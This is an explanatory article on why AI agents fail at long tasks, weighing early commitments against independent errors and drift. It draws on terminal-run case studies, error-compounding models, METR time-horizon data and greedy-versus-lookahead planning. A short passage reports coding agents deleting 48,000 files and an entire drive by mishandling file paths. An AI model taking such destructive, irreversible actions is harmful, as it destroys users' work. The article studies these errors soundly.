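# Why AI agents' failures often trace back to early commitments rather than individual steps

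## What counts as a commitment, and what the claim says

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads the situation, chooses an action and sees the result, then repeats this until it finishes the task or runs out of turns. Agents repair software, search the web and report what they find, operate other programs and play games. They often fail at longer tasks. A common explanation in recent research is that these failures usually go back to something the agent settled early, such as an assumption about the task or a plan for doing it, and that the later steps were mostly reasonable given that beginning. This explanation concerns honest mistakes, not attempts to evade oversight.

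### The loop and its vocabulary

Many agents follow a pattern called ReAct, from a 2022 paper, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Each turn has a thought (the model's written reasoning), an action (such as a command, search or click) and an observation (what the action returns). *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) counts each such triple as one step, which is the usual meaning of the word. The full sequence of steps in one attempt is called a trajectory, or a run.

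*Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) writes the loop down formally. At step *t* the model receives a context

c_t = (s, q, r_1, a_1, o_1, …, r_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1})

where s is the agent's standing instructions, q is the task, and r, a and o are the thoughts, actions and observations so far. The model produces a new thought from c_t, then an action from c_t and that thought, and the environment returns the next observation. In this scheme the context only grows. A sentence that the model wrote at step 2 is still part of its input at step 20, whether or not the sentence was true. The environment carries the past forward too, since a file in the wrong folder stays there until something moves it.

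Some definitions of a trajectory leave out the agent's thoughts. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026), for example, defines it as the sequence of actions and observations. An assumption often appears only in the thoughts, if it appears at all, so an overseer who reads the shorter record may never see it.

Developers normally cap the number of steps an agent can take, because without an effective limit it can keep calling its tools indefinitely. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) examines this fault. The horizon is the number of *dependent* steps a task requires, which is different from the cap. Renaming a hundred unrelated files takes a hundred steps but has a short horizon, because a mistake with one file doesn't affect the next. The horizon is long for a task such as building a program in which each part calls the previous one.

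### A website in the wrong folder

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a clear example of the pattern from a large set of failed terminal runs they annotated. The model, GPT-5, used Terminus 2, a program that passes the model's commands to a terminal and returns the output. At each step the model supplies an analysis, a plan, the commands to run and a marker for whether the task is complete. The task came from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks. Each has a written instruction, a self-contained computing environment, a set of tests and a reference solution (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). The tests check only the machine's final state, so intermediate steps are not scored.

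The agent had to build a website inside a git repository, a folder whose history the program git tracks. At step 2 it was in a folder called /app and issued a line of commands to search for the repository and move into it. The line printed nothing. A successful change of directory also prints nothing, so the agent assumed it had moved, but it was still in /app. The search covered only what was below the current folder and probably found nothing. In that case, the rest of the line changes to the folder the agent is already in, which produces no error message.

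At step 6 the agent tried to set up a git branch and then started building the site. Zhao and colleagues show no output here either, which is odd because git ordinarily prints an error when someone runs those commands outside a repository. From step 7 to step 22 the agent wrote every page of the site into /app. At step 23 it tried to stage the finished work, and git printed "fatal: not a git repository". This was the run's first error message, 21 steps after the failed change of directory.

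Zhao and colleagues mark three moments in a run like this. The decisive error, here at step 2, determines the eventual failure. Lock-in, here at step 6, is the point after which they observe no recovery. The first observable sign of trouble comes at step 23. The four steps from the decisive error to lock-in are the fix window, in which the agent might still have recovered. The next 17 steps are the lag, when the run had locked in but still looked normal.

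Annotators assign these labels in hindsight. "Lock-in" means that nobody saw the agent recover, and Zhao and colleagues say explicitly that it does not mean recovery was impossible. A person who saw that error at step 23 would probably have searched the whole disk for the repository and copied the pages over.

The decisive error can also come after the agent's first mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) uses "first mistake" for the earliest step that an agent gets wrong. It helps to be stricter and count only steps that were wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. An agent may misread a file at step 3, recover by step 5, and make the error that causes the run to fail at step 30. It may also make a sensible guess from misleading evidence, in which case the decisive error was not a mistake in this stricter sense. The website run is a borderline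 case. It was sensible for the agent to try to enter the repository, but careless to build on the result without checking the current folder, which takes one short command.

### Slips and commitments

The psychologist James Reason, who studied accidents in aviation and other industries, distinguished slips, where a sound plan is carried out wrongly, from mistakes, where an inadequate plan is carried out as intended. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of one of Reason's books, quotes the judgement that mistakes are much harder to detect and "can pass unnoticed for long periods". An agent that types "git comit" has made a slip. Git rejects the command, the agent corrects the spelling at the next step, and no later work depends on the error.

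A commitment is a belief, plan or design choice that later steps build on and that becomes hard to reverse. Reversing it usually takes little work at first. At step 3 of the website run, the agent could have corrected its belief that it was inside the repository with a command or two, but by step 22 a whole website depended on that belief.

An agent must settle some things to finish a task, so committing is not in itself a fault. Mehta and Datta use the term "premature commitment" only for cases where settling early prevents useful revision. They point out that a run can look coherent around its first reading of a problem, whether that reading is right or wrong. *UltraHorizon* (2025) uses the term "in-context locking" for a related condition, in which agents stay fixed on their initial patterns, assumptions or habits and have no mechanism for adjusting them.

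How costly is a given commitment to reverse? Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DeepRewind*, propose a formula, for agents that search the web and write research reports. They score a proposed commitment on how far it narrows the competing hypotheses (κ), how much contrary information it suppresses (λ), and how much later work the agent would have to retract or redo if the commitment proved false (γ). With equal weights, irreversibility is the average of the three:

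IRR = (κ + λ + γ) / 3

They then multiply by (1 − TC), where TC estimates how likely later steps are to expose a contradiction. In one setting of their system, the agent may commit only if the product is below 0.35. Suppose a claim scores 0.6 on all three counts. If later searches will very probably test it (TC = 0.8), the product is 0.12 and the agent may commit. If later searches are very unlikely to test it (TC = 0.1), the product is 0.54 and the system blocks the commitment. The numbers are rough, because a language model supplies the estimates and Abaskohi and colleagues did not check them against true values. The formula's structure is still helpful, because a belief that the next few steps will test is fairly safe to adopt even when much depends on it. The belief about the folder was dangerous because writing web pages did nothing to test it.

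Even when an error message appears, the agent may not discover its mistake. In another run that Zhao and colleagues describe, an agent had to create a shared folder and set permissions on it. It put "sudo", which requests administrator rights, in front of its first command and got the error "sudo: not found". This means only that the sudo program is missing, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. Its second command was written to create the folder without sudo and, only if that worked, to call sudo for something else. The same error came back, which implies that the folder now existed. The agent took the error as a second refusal and ended up building everything in its home directory, which was the administrator's own. It had full rights all along. The agent misread evidence that it had from the first command, while in the website run there was almost no evidence to read.

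The website run also shows how an error much like a slip can become a commitment. A command did not do what the agent intended, and the next steps built on it. The HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns that errors can be hard to place in a single category, and with agents the category often depends on what happens afterwards.

### Four claims that travel together

Someone who says that agents fail because of early commitments may mean that the error comes early in the run, that it involves a high-level choice such as a plan or a design, that its effects appear late, or that it is hard to reverse. Often the speaker means all four, though each can be true without the others.

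An error can occur early without being a commitment. For example, an agent might misspell its first command, see the terminal reject it, and correct it in the second step.

A decision can be high-level without being early or hard to reverse. For example, suppose that near the end of a long programming job, an agent decides to restructure how the program stores its data. The idea is bad, but the tests fail within a minute and the agent restores the previous version with a single command.

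A step can cause problems that appear much later and still be easy to undo. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an agent system in daily use whose jobs contained snippets of code that suppress error messages, which people or agents had copied from other jobs. Suppose an agent pastes in one such line, of no great importance, halfway through a run. Much later, another part of the job fails, and nobody notices because the line discards the error message. Once someone finds the line, they can delete it in a moment.

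An action can also be irreversible without having the other features of a commitment. In September 2026 a developer reported that the coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, which relied on the developer's own, since deleted, post. The agent was rebuilding a testing environment when it treated junctions, which are pointers to folders elsewhere, as real folders and followed them into the live files, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The damage was immediate and didn't come from a flawed overall plan, but the project's file history could not be recovered. The AI Incident Database describes a similar accident with Google's Antigravity tool in 2025, in which an error in reading a file path during a routine clean-up directed the delete command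 at an entire drive.

In cases like these, a large loss need not come from a large misjudgement. James Reason's chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* warns against assuming a "false symmetry" between the causes of an error and its effects. One of Reason's examples is the 1986 Chernobyl reactor disaster, in which a commonplace slip at the controls was necessary for the explosion but not enough to cause it alone.

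The website run supports the four claims unevenly. The error came early and its consequences came late, but it is doubtful that the error was hard to reverse. It was also not high-level in any ordinary sense, because the plan to enter the repository and build the site there was good and only the change of directory failed. Evidence that errors come early is therefore not yet evidence that agents choose bad plans, though writers easily treat it as such.

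### Three accounts of why long runs fail

The early-commitment account has two rivals. In the simpler one, failures come from independent errors. Each step has a small chance of error, an error at one step doesn't affect the next, and long runs fail more often because they contain more steps. On this view, the start of a run deserves no special attention.

In the early-commitment account, one choice near the start largely decides the outcome. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) makes a strong version of this claim, that short-sighted deviations early in a run grow over time until the run collapses irreversibly. This version covers three of the four claims.

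According to the drift account, a failed run has no turning point. For example, an agent might set out to research why a bridge collapsed, let each search follow naturally from the last result, and end with a competent report on the price of steel. No single search was a blunder, so a reader of the run would struggle to say where it went wrong.

In practice, descriptions of failure mix these accounts. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes unverified assumptions, including some about the working directory, and small errors that compound until the agent drifts off its goal. The website run fits that description quite well, but it also has a turning point that is easy to find.

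One way to distinguish the accounts is to imagine correcting one step of a failed run and letting the agent continue from there. If an early commitment decided the run, correcting it should rescue the whole attempt, while correcting a later step should achieve little. If the failure came from independent slips, the correction removes one error and leaves the rest of the run as risky as before. If the agent was drifting, it would return to the goal for a while and then drift again. The website run seems clearly to fit the early-commitment account, because moving the agent into the right folder at step 3 would probably have made all its later work usable, while moving one page at step 15 would have saved only that page. Most runs are harder to diagnose, and different runs may well fail in different ways.

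The answer affects how a reviewer with limited time should oversee an agent. If slips are independent, the reviewer should spread checks across all the steps. If early commitments decide the outcome, the reviewer should concentrate on opening assumptions and plans. If agents drift, the reviewer should compare the work with the original goal at intervals.

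## How small errors add up, and how one error leads to another

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, and any error ruins the run. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ, so longer runs are more likely to fail. At 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step run succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). At 99.9%, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

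Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to some level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an even chance of success, this gives about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point would hardly show on a test of single steps, yet it makes the feasible run ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues offer this as an illustration and don't claim that real agents satisfy the assumptions. They note that the AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, which had a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The formula can support pessimism about long runs, but it can also support optimism about the next improvement in p.

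The model also predicts where the first error will fall. With 99% accuracy and 100 steps, 62% of failed runs have their first error in the first half. With 95% accuracy, 93% do. Every step is equally risky, but an error at step 80 can be the first only if the previous 79 steps went well. So early first errors are evidence against independent errors only if they come earlier than the model predicts.

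### Does an agent have a half-life?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how agents' success falls as tasks get longer. It rates each task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time.

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task could explain these results, though he called the evidence "merely suggestive". The agent would then have a half-life h, like a radioactive atom, and its chance of completing a task of length t would be 2^(−t/h). An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks, but it would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks shorter than a minute.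 This is the pⁿ model with human minutes in place of steps.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/c)^k)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, c sets the time scale, and k describes how the risk of failure changes over time. The risk stays constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. In February 2026, Ord accepted this analysis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the assumption of constant risk.

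If the risk of failure fell as a task went on, that would fit the early-commitment account, because the start would be the most dangerous part. Hamilton suggests that humans show a similar pattern, rarely failing later if they understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes. But the curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones and doesn't follow the risk through a single task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that we therefore can't safely infer from the curve how risk changes during a task.

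Suppose an agent's risk of failure is constant within every task, but its half-life is eight hours on half of the tasks and one hour on the other half. The agent completes 71% of tasks that are one hour long, so the success rate falls by 29% in the first hour. Between four and eight hours, it falls by only about 10% per hour, because nearly all the successes at those lengths are on the easier tasks. From the combined curve alone, the agent would seem to become safer as it worked. Zhao proves that a mixture of constant risks can reproduce any Weibull curve with k at or below 1.

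METR's results suggest that tasks differ in this way. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR now runs each task six times, and if every run were a coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would give six identical results. Random slips spread evenly over time can't explain such consistency. The agent may lack a skill that some tasks need, or some tasks may lead it into the same wrong assumption on every attempt.

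Repeated runs also allow a better test of how risk changes. If the failure rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task of the same kind, so both short runs should succeed as often as the long one does. Zhao found that leading models succeeded at both short runs more often than at the long one, which means that doubling a task's length more than doubled the risk. This held for all five leading models in METR's older data and for three of the five that Zhao could test in the newer data, using runs from separate batches. When Zhao kept only tasks that people had completed while being timed, it held for three of the five in the older data and for none of ten in the newer.

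The result could mean that the risk rises as an agent works through a task, or that longer tasks are harder from their first step. To test whether the second can happen, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple arithmetic in which each result fed into the next calculation. When the task ended at step 24, the model got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same task continued to step 48, it got the first 24 steps right in only 573 of 800. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop, and the longer lists accounted for about half of it. These were arithmetic exercises, with no tools and no environment that responded to the model, but they show that a step doesn't have a fixed accuracy p that carries over from a short task to a long one.

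METR's curve is a poor guide to the timing of failures for other reasons too. Its shape depends heavily on a few failures at very easy tasks. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9 when the analyst counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, even though this could only improve the model's record. Several differently shaped curves, including the Weibull, predicted results on held-out tasks about equally well. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an explanation that doesn't involve steps. It treats a task's length as a difficulty rating and each attempt as a match between agent and task, as in chess. On that view, the curve contains no information about when in a run the agent fails.

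The evidence is also weakest for the longest tasks. METR considers measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the abilities it tracks as getting harder to measure. So far, the horizon data count against the simplest version of independent slips, in which one constant risk applies to all tasks, but they don't favour early commitments over drift.

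### Errors in a plan that cannot be wrong

Models can fail at long tasks even when they have nothing to plan. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Since the model was given both the plan (which words to look up) and the knowledge (the dictionary), it could fail only in execution.

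The researchers first tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. Under the pⁿ model, that corresponds to about 95.5% accuracy per turn, so accuracy must have fallen after the first turn. Sinha and colleagues confirmed this by scoring each turn separately. They counted an addition as correct if it was right given the model's previous total, even when that total was already wrong.

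Accuracy might fall because the conversation gets longer, or because the model sees its own earlier mistakes and makes more of them, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models they tested, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were still almost perfect, but their accuracy fell as the share of inserted errors rose. Larger models coped better with length but were no less prone to self-conditioning.

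A language model learns in training to produce likely continuations of a text, and after a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation. Unlike errors that follow from a commitment, the later mistakes don't logically depend on the earlier ones, since adding 12 to a wrong total is no harder than adding 12 to the right one. An overseer who corrected the old answers would still improve the next one by removing the bad examples.

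The result was different for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models' accuracy stayed stable at turn 100, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two causes. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task instead of continuing the text, and the system deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh at each turn. Removing earlier turns also reduced the effect of earlier errors in models that don't reason, which supports the second explanation. Asking those models to check their own answers helped only partly.

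Reasoning also let models do far more work in a single turn. The researchers measured the most words each model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Without written reasoning, even very large models couldn't handle more than six. These are all 2025 models, and newer ones have since replaced them.

The experiment shows that a long run can fail without a bad plan, which is the strongest point in favour of the independent-slip account. How far this applies to agents is less clear. Sinha and colleagues read labelled failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in roughly 20% of those from GAIA (general research questions), 33% from WebShop (online shopping) and 48% from ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game). However, they were searching for descriptions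 of agents that repeated earlier mistakes, and they acknowledge that judging whether a step is correct in these tasks is subjective. Self-conditioning also doesn't explain why the agent that built its website in the wrong folder failed, since its later steps were competent.

### Errors that come in bursts

Errors cluster in real agent runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* uses runs in which every step is labeled correct or incorrect. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, which here means tasks in a terminal, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

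The simplest model that allows for this has two states, correct and wrong, and the chance of an error depends only on the state of the previous step. Call the chance of an error a after a correct step and b after a wrong one. In the long run, a steady share w of all steps is wrong. Those wrong steps follow either a correct step or another wrong one, so

w = (1 − w)a + wb

and therefore

w = a / (1 + a − b)

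For software engineering, this is 0.030 / 0.626, or about 4.8%, and for computer use it is 0.053 / 0.472, or about 11.2%. A burst of errors lasts 1 / (1 − b) steps on average.

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance of an error after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Long-run share of wrong steps in the model | 4.8% | 11.2% |
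| Share of wrong steps in the labelled runs | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Average length of a burst, in steps | 1.7 | 2.4 |

The close match between the third and fourth rows is a check on the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that only the previous step matters. Every burst has a beginning and nearly all have an end, so almost any sequence of labels would produce a similar match.

Clustering makes error-free runs more common than they would be if errors were independent. With independent errors at the average software-engineering rate of 4.8% per step, a 30-step run would have a 23% chance of containing no errors. In the two-state model, a run of the same length that starts from a correct state has a 40% chance (0.97^30), because the same number of errors falls into fewer runs. An overseer who knows only the average rate would overestimate how many runs contain errors and underestimate how many errors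 each of those runs contains.

In the two-state model, the effect of an error also fades very quickly. The extra risk from one wrong step is multiplied by b − a at each further step. Five steps after an error in software engineering, the chance of another is about 5.5%, hardly above the long-run 4.8%. In computer use it is about 15%, against 11.2%. A mistake at step 2 would have almost no influence at step 23. This kind of model can describe an agent that gets a command wrong several times and then gets it right, but not the website run, where a failure at step 2 spoiled everything up to step 23.

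Step labels can also miss that kind of damage. The annotators judged each step on the evidence the agent had at the time, so writing a good web page in the wrong folder may well count as correct if nothing has yet shown the agent that the folder is wrong. A commitment can therefore ruin a run even when only one step is labeled wrong. Several wrong steps close together may also be harmless if the agent recovers.

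The idea that one error leads to others has an older source in imitation learning, where a program learns a job by copying an expert's recorded decisions. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analyzed a program that errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert normally meets. After an error, the program may enter a situation that the recordings don't cover, and it may then err at every remaining step. They proved that, in the worst case, its total penalty for errors over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as εT², so the gap can grow with the square of the number of steps.

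If ε = 0.001 and the program never recovers from its first error, a run of 100 steps will contain 4.9 wrong steps on average, and a run of 200 steps will contain 18.8, nearly four times as many. If errors were independent, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. The labelled agent runs are far from this worst case, at least step by step, because the step after a wrong one was correct about 60% of the time in software engineering and 42% in computer use. With recovery rates like these, the number of wrong steps in the two-state model grows roughly in proportion to the length of the run.

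### Does one error cause the next?

The jump in the error rate from 3.0% after a correct step to 40.4% after a wrong one could come from hard tasks rather than from errors causing more errors. Suppose 8% of all steps belong to very hard runs, in which the agent has a 50% chance of getting each step wrong, and in all other runs that chance is 1%, with no error influencing another. Overall, a step would then be wrong 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 41% of the time after a wrong one, because a wrong step probably comes from a hard run, where the next step is also more likely to be wrong.

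This example is deliberately crude, and real difficulty also varies within a run. An agent may reach a hard part of a job, make several unrelated mistakes there and move on. The labelling may add to the clustering, since an agent that retries a failed command unchanged has another step marked wrong, and an annotator who has just marked one step wrong may check the next more closely. In the same study, a language model sorted the mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones, and found more consequences late in the runs. The model's sorting was a judgement based on reading the runs and didn't test what caused the mistakes.

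Comparing runs of the same task would remove some of this confusion, because the task's overall difficulty would be the same. But one run may work in a difficult part of the code that another avoids, and its errors there would still cluster without causing each other.

To test whether one error causes another, an experiment has to change the errors and keep everything else fixed. Sinha and colleagues did this by planting wrong answers in the history while keeping the word to look up and the length of the conversation the same. Their result is good evidence that earlier errors cause later ones in models that answer without reasoning, and that they don't in the Qwen3 reasoning models, at least for running sums. Zhao did nearly the reverse by removing the model's own earlier work. When Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 of the arithmetic chain as a new task, starting from the correct value at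 step 24, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. But the new task also had shorter lists of numbers, so the improvement can't be attributed to removing past errors alone.

To run the equivalent experiment on an agent doing a real job, an experimenter would copy a run that is correct up to some step, add a plausible error to one copy, and continue both copies several times. If errors cause errors, the runs with the added error should go wrong more often afterwards. The result would depend heavily on which error the experimenter chose. The agent would probably correct a misspelled command at once, while a false belief about the current folder might cause no further wrong steps and still make the run fail. The experimenter would therefore have to record both the later step errors and the final result, because either one alone would miss part of the added error's effect.

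## Why choosing the best-looking next step can commit an agent to a bad path

An early choice can ruin a run even when every later step is sound. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Zehong Wang and colleagues, January 2026) attributes this to step-by-step reasoning, in which an agent takes whichever available action looks best now. The paper calls this rule for choosing actions a greedy policy. It argues that the policy is adequate for short tasks, but that on long ones it commits the agent to paths whose drawbacks appear only later.

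This fault differs from the one in the website run, where the agent didn't check which folder it was in. A greedy agent may know everything about its present situation and still choose badly, because how good a step is depends on what it leads to later.

### The greedy rule and two ways to improve it

Wang and colleagues describe a task as a set of states. A state s is everything about the current situation that affects what can happen next, and A(s) is the set of actions available there. Taking action a always leads to the same next state, T(s, a), where T is called the transition rule. Each move earns a reward r, and the return R of a run is the sum of its rewards over H steps. The agent judges each action by a local score u(s, a), which measures how good the action looks from the current state. The greedy policy is then:

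a_t = the action in A(s_t) with the highest u(s_t, a)

Agents seldom write u down as a number. It stands for how sensible each command seems to the agent after a paragraph of reasoning. More reasoning may improve the score, but the rule stays greedy as long as the agent judges only the next action.

Suppose action A earns a reward of 5 now and nothing later, while action B earns 1 now and 10 at the next step. A greedy agent, which compares only immediate rewards, takes A and finishes with 5. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares totals of 5 and 11 and takes B. A coding agent faces a similar choice when it can either make a failing test pass at once by treating one input as a special case, or first restructure a function that later features will need.

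Beam search is a common way to avoid settling on one path too soon. It keeps a fixed number of partial paths, ranks them by their total score so far and discards the rest. In the example, a beam of width two finds the better path, because A and B both survive the first step and B then overtakes A. But it fails if a second action also scores 5 at the first step and nothing later. That action and A fill both places, so the search discards B before the 10 appears. A beam of width eight fails in the same way if there are eight such actions. This is plausible with language models, since eight wordings of the same bad idea would be enough.

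Lookahead judges each action by simulating what would follow from it for a fixed number of steps. Two-step lookahead finds the reward of 10 no matter how many decoys there are. But if B gives a reward of 1 at the first step, nothing at the second, and 10 at the third, two-step lookahead compares 5 with 1 and chooses A. Three-step lookahead would find the 10, but would miss it if it came any later.

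### Three propositions

Wang and colleagues turn these examples into three propositions. The first concerns greedy choice. For any horizon H of at least 2 and any number M, however large, there is a task on which

R(best path) − R(greedy path) ≥ M

The proof needs only two actions, a and b. Neither gives an immediate reward, but a has the higher local score. Only b leads to a later reward, M. The greedy policy chooses by local score, so it takes a and gets no reward.

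According to the second proposition, beam search of any fixed width can lose just as much. The proof uses one more decoy than the beam can hold and gives each decoy a score of 1 and the good action a score of 0. The search drops the good action at the first cut and can't get it back.

The third proposition shows that lookahead can outperform both. On the task from the first proof, a policy that simulates one step beyond each action computes 0 + 0 for a and 0 + M for b, so it chooses b. Because M can be arbitrarily large, the gain from one step of lookahead can be too.

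An appendix gives the limit of this remedy. If lookahead counts only the next k rewards, and R_max is the largest reward a single step can bring, then on some tasks the policy falls short of the best path by at least

R_max × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The proof chains together many choices between a good action and a decoy, and each good choice pays off k + 1 steps later, just out of view. On a 13-step task, two-step lookahead can miss four rewards and five-step lookahead can miss two. The bound reaches zero only when the lookahead covers all but one of the steps.

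These are all worst-case results, so they show that bad tasks exist but not how often agents encounter them. The first proof also relies on an arbitrary local score, which ranks the wrong action higher even though both actions give the same initial reward. Any rule that follows a score unrelated to the outcome can perform badly, so the proposition has little bearing on agents whose scores are roughly right.

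The two policies in the third proposition differ in both how far they look ahead and what they know. The lookahead policy receives the true transition rule and the true rewards, while the greedy policy has only u. In the proof, u is zero everywhere after the first step, so a lookahead policy that had to judge its simulated futures by u would also choose a. Part of the advantage therefore comes from better information. The example with 5 and 11 is a fairer comparison, because both agents judge by the same payments and differ only in how many they count. But the lookahead agent still has to be given the future payments, and a coding agent isn't told how its program will behave ten changes from now.

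### Traps in a graph of facts

Wang and colleagues tested how often greedy choice goes wrong in practice by using questions over a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and things joined by labelled relations. An agent asked where a film's director was born starts at the film, follows the "director" relation to a person, and then follows "place of birth" to a city. Each move along a relation is called a hop. The researchers used three established sets of questions. Most questions in WebQSP take one or two hops, those in ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) typically take two to four, and GrailQA has more varied and complex combinations.

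For every question, the researchers gave the agent a part of the graph that contained at least one valid path to the answer, so missing information could not explain a failure. They changed only the rule for choosing moves in two existing agent programs, Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph. They ran these with four models from 2024: LLaMA 3.1 8B, LLaMA 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. None of them is a reasoning model in the current sense.

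The researchers also looked for "myopic traps" at the first move. An action was a trap if it ranked among the best by local score but led somewhere much worse than an alternative did, such as a region from which the agent could reach the answer only by a much longer path or not at all. They identified traps from the graph itself, without using any agent's behavior, and required each question to have at least one good first move.

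| | Greedy | Beam search, width 8 | Lookahead, 2 steps | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, WebQSP | 78.2% | 81.8% | 84.7% | 89.9% |
| Correct answers, CWQ | 59.8% | 63.3% | 66.5% | 71.8% |
| Correct answers, GrailQA | 76.5% | 79.0% | 81.6% | 87.8% |
| First move was a trap | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Reached the answer after a first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

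The last column is the researchers' own method. Accuracy is an average over models and agent programs, and the bottom three rows average over the question sets.

More than half of the greedy agent's first moves were traps, and after a first error it almost never reached the answer. Some of this apparent support for the early-commitment account comes from the set-up, because the first error can hardly come late on questions of a few hops. If an agent had an even chance of error at every step, independently of the others, the first error in a failed three-step run would also fall at step 1.6 on average. The low recovery rate is better evidence, because if errors were independent, one wrong step wouldn't so often keep the agent from the answer. But recovery also depends on the task. A greedy walk through a graph has few ways back, whereas an agent at a terminal can usually return to the previous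 folder.

The trap rates also can't cover the same set of questions as the accuracy figures. On GrailQA, 58.7% of greedy first moves were traps, and the agent recovered from 4.8% of its first errors. If these rates held for all questions, at most about 44% of answers could be right, counting the 41.3% of runs that avoided a trap and the few that recovered. Yet greedy accuracy on GrailQA was at least 71.7% for every model. The trap rates most likely cover only questions where a trap existed, in which case they overstate how often an agent meets one.

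Beam search fell into first-move traps more often than greedy choice did (71.9% against 55.6%), but it also recovered about twice as often and answered more questions correctly on all three sets. An agent's first move therefore did not determine which method did better overall.

Wang and colleagues report that greedy accuracy collapses as the number of required hops grows, and that beam search delays the decline without preventing it. Their account predicts this, although pⁿ also predicts that accuracy falls with length. Stronger evidence would be a benefit from planning that grew with length, but the benefit barely grew across the three sets. FLARE beat greedy choice by 11.7 percentage points on WebQSP, which has short questions, and by 12.0 on CWQ, which has longer ones. It removed a larger share of the wrong answers on WebQSP. The sets differ in more than length, so this is only a rough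 check.

### FLARE

FLARE stands for Future-aware Lookahead with Reward Estimation. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs made famous, to decide each move. From the current state, FLARE runs 16 simulations of up to three steps each. A language model limits the search by proposing at most eight actions in any state. Within a simulation, FLARE picks the action with the highest value of

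Q(s, a) + c √( log N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1) )

Here Q(s, a) is the average result of earlier simulations that took action a in state s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s, a) is the number of times simulations tried a in s. The second term is large for actions the search has rarely tried, which keeps it from settling too early on one action. The constant c, set at 1.4, controls the weight of this term.

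When a simulation ends, a language model scores the whole path by comparing it with other sampled paths. FLARE then passes the score back to every action on the path and updates each action's average score, Q. After the last simulation, it commits only to the next action with the highest Q, carries it out, and plans again from the new state.

Passing values backward lets a distant result change an early choice. Suppose B in the earlier example leads to a second choice, between rewards of 10 and 0. If half the simulations through B reach the 10, B averages (11 + 1) / 2 = 6, which is higher than A's 5. If only a quarter reach it, B averages 3.5 and A looks better, although the search has already found a path worth 11. The formula reduces this risk by sending later simulations toward the better continuation, so B's average tends to rise as the search goes on.

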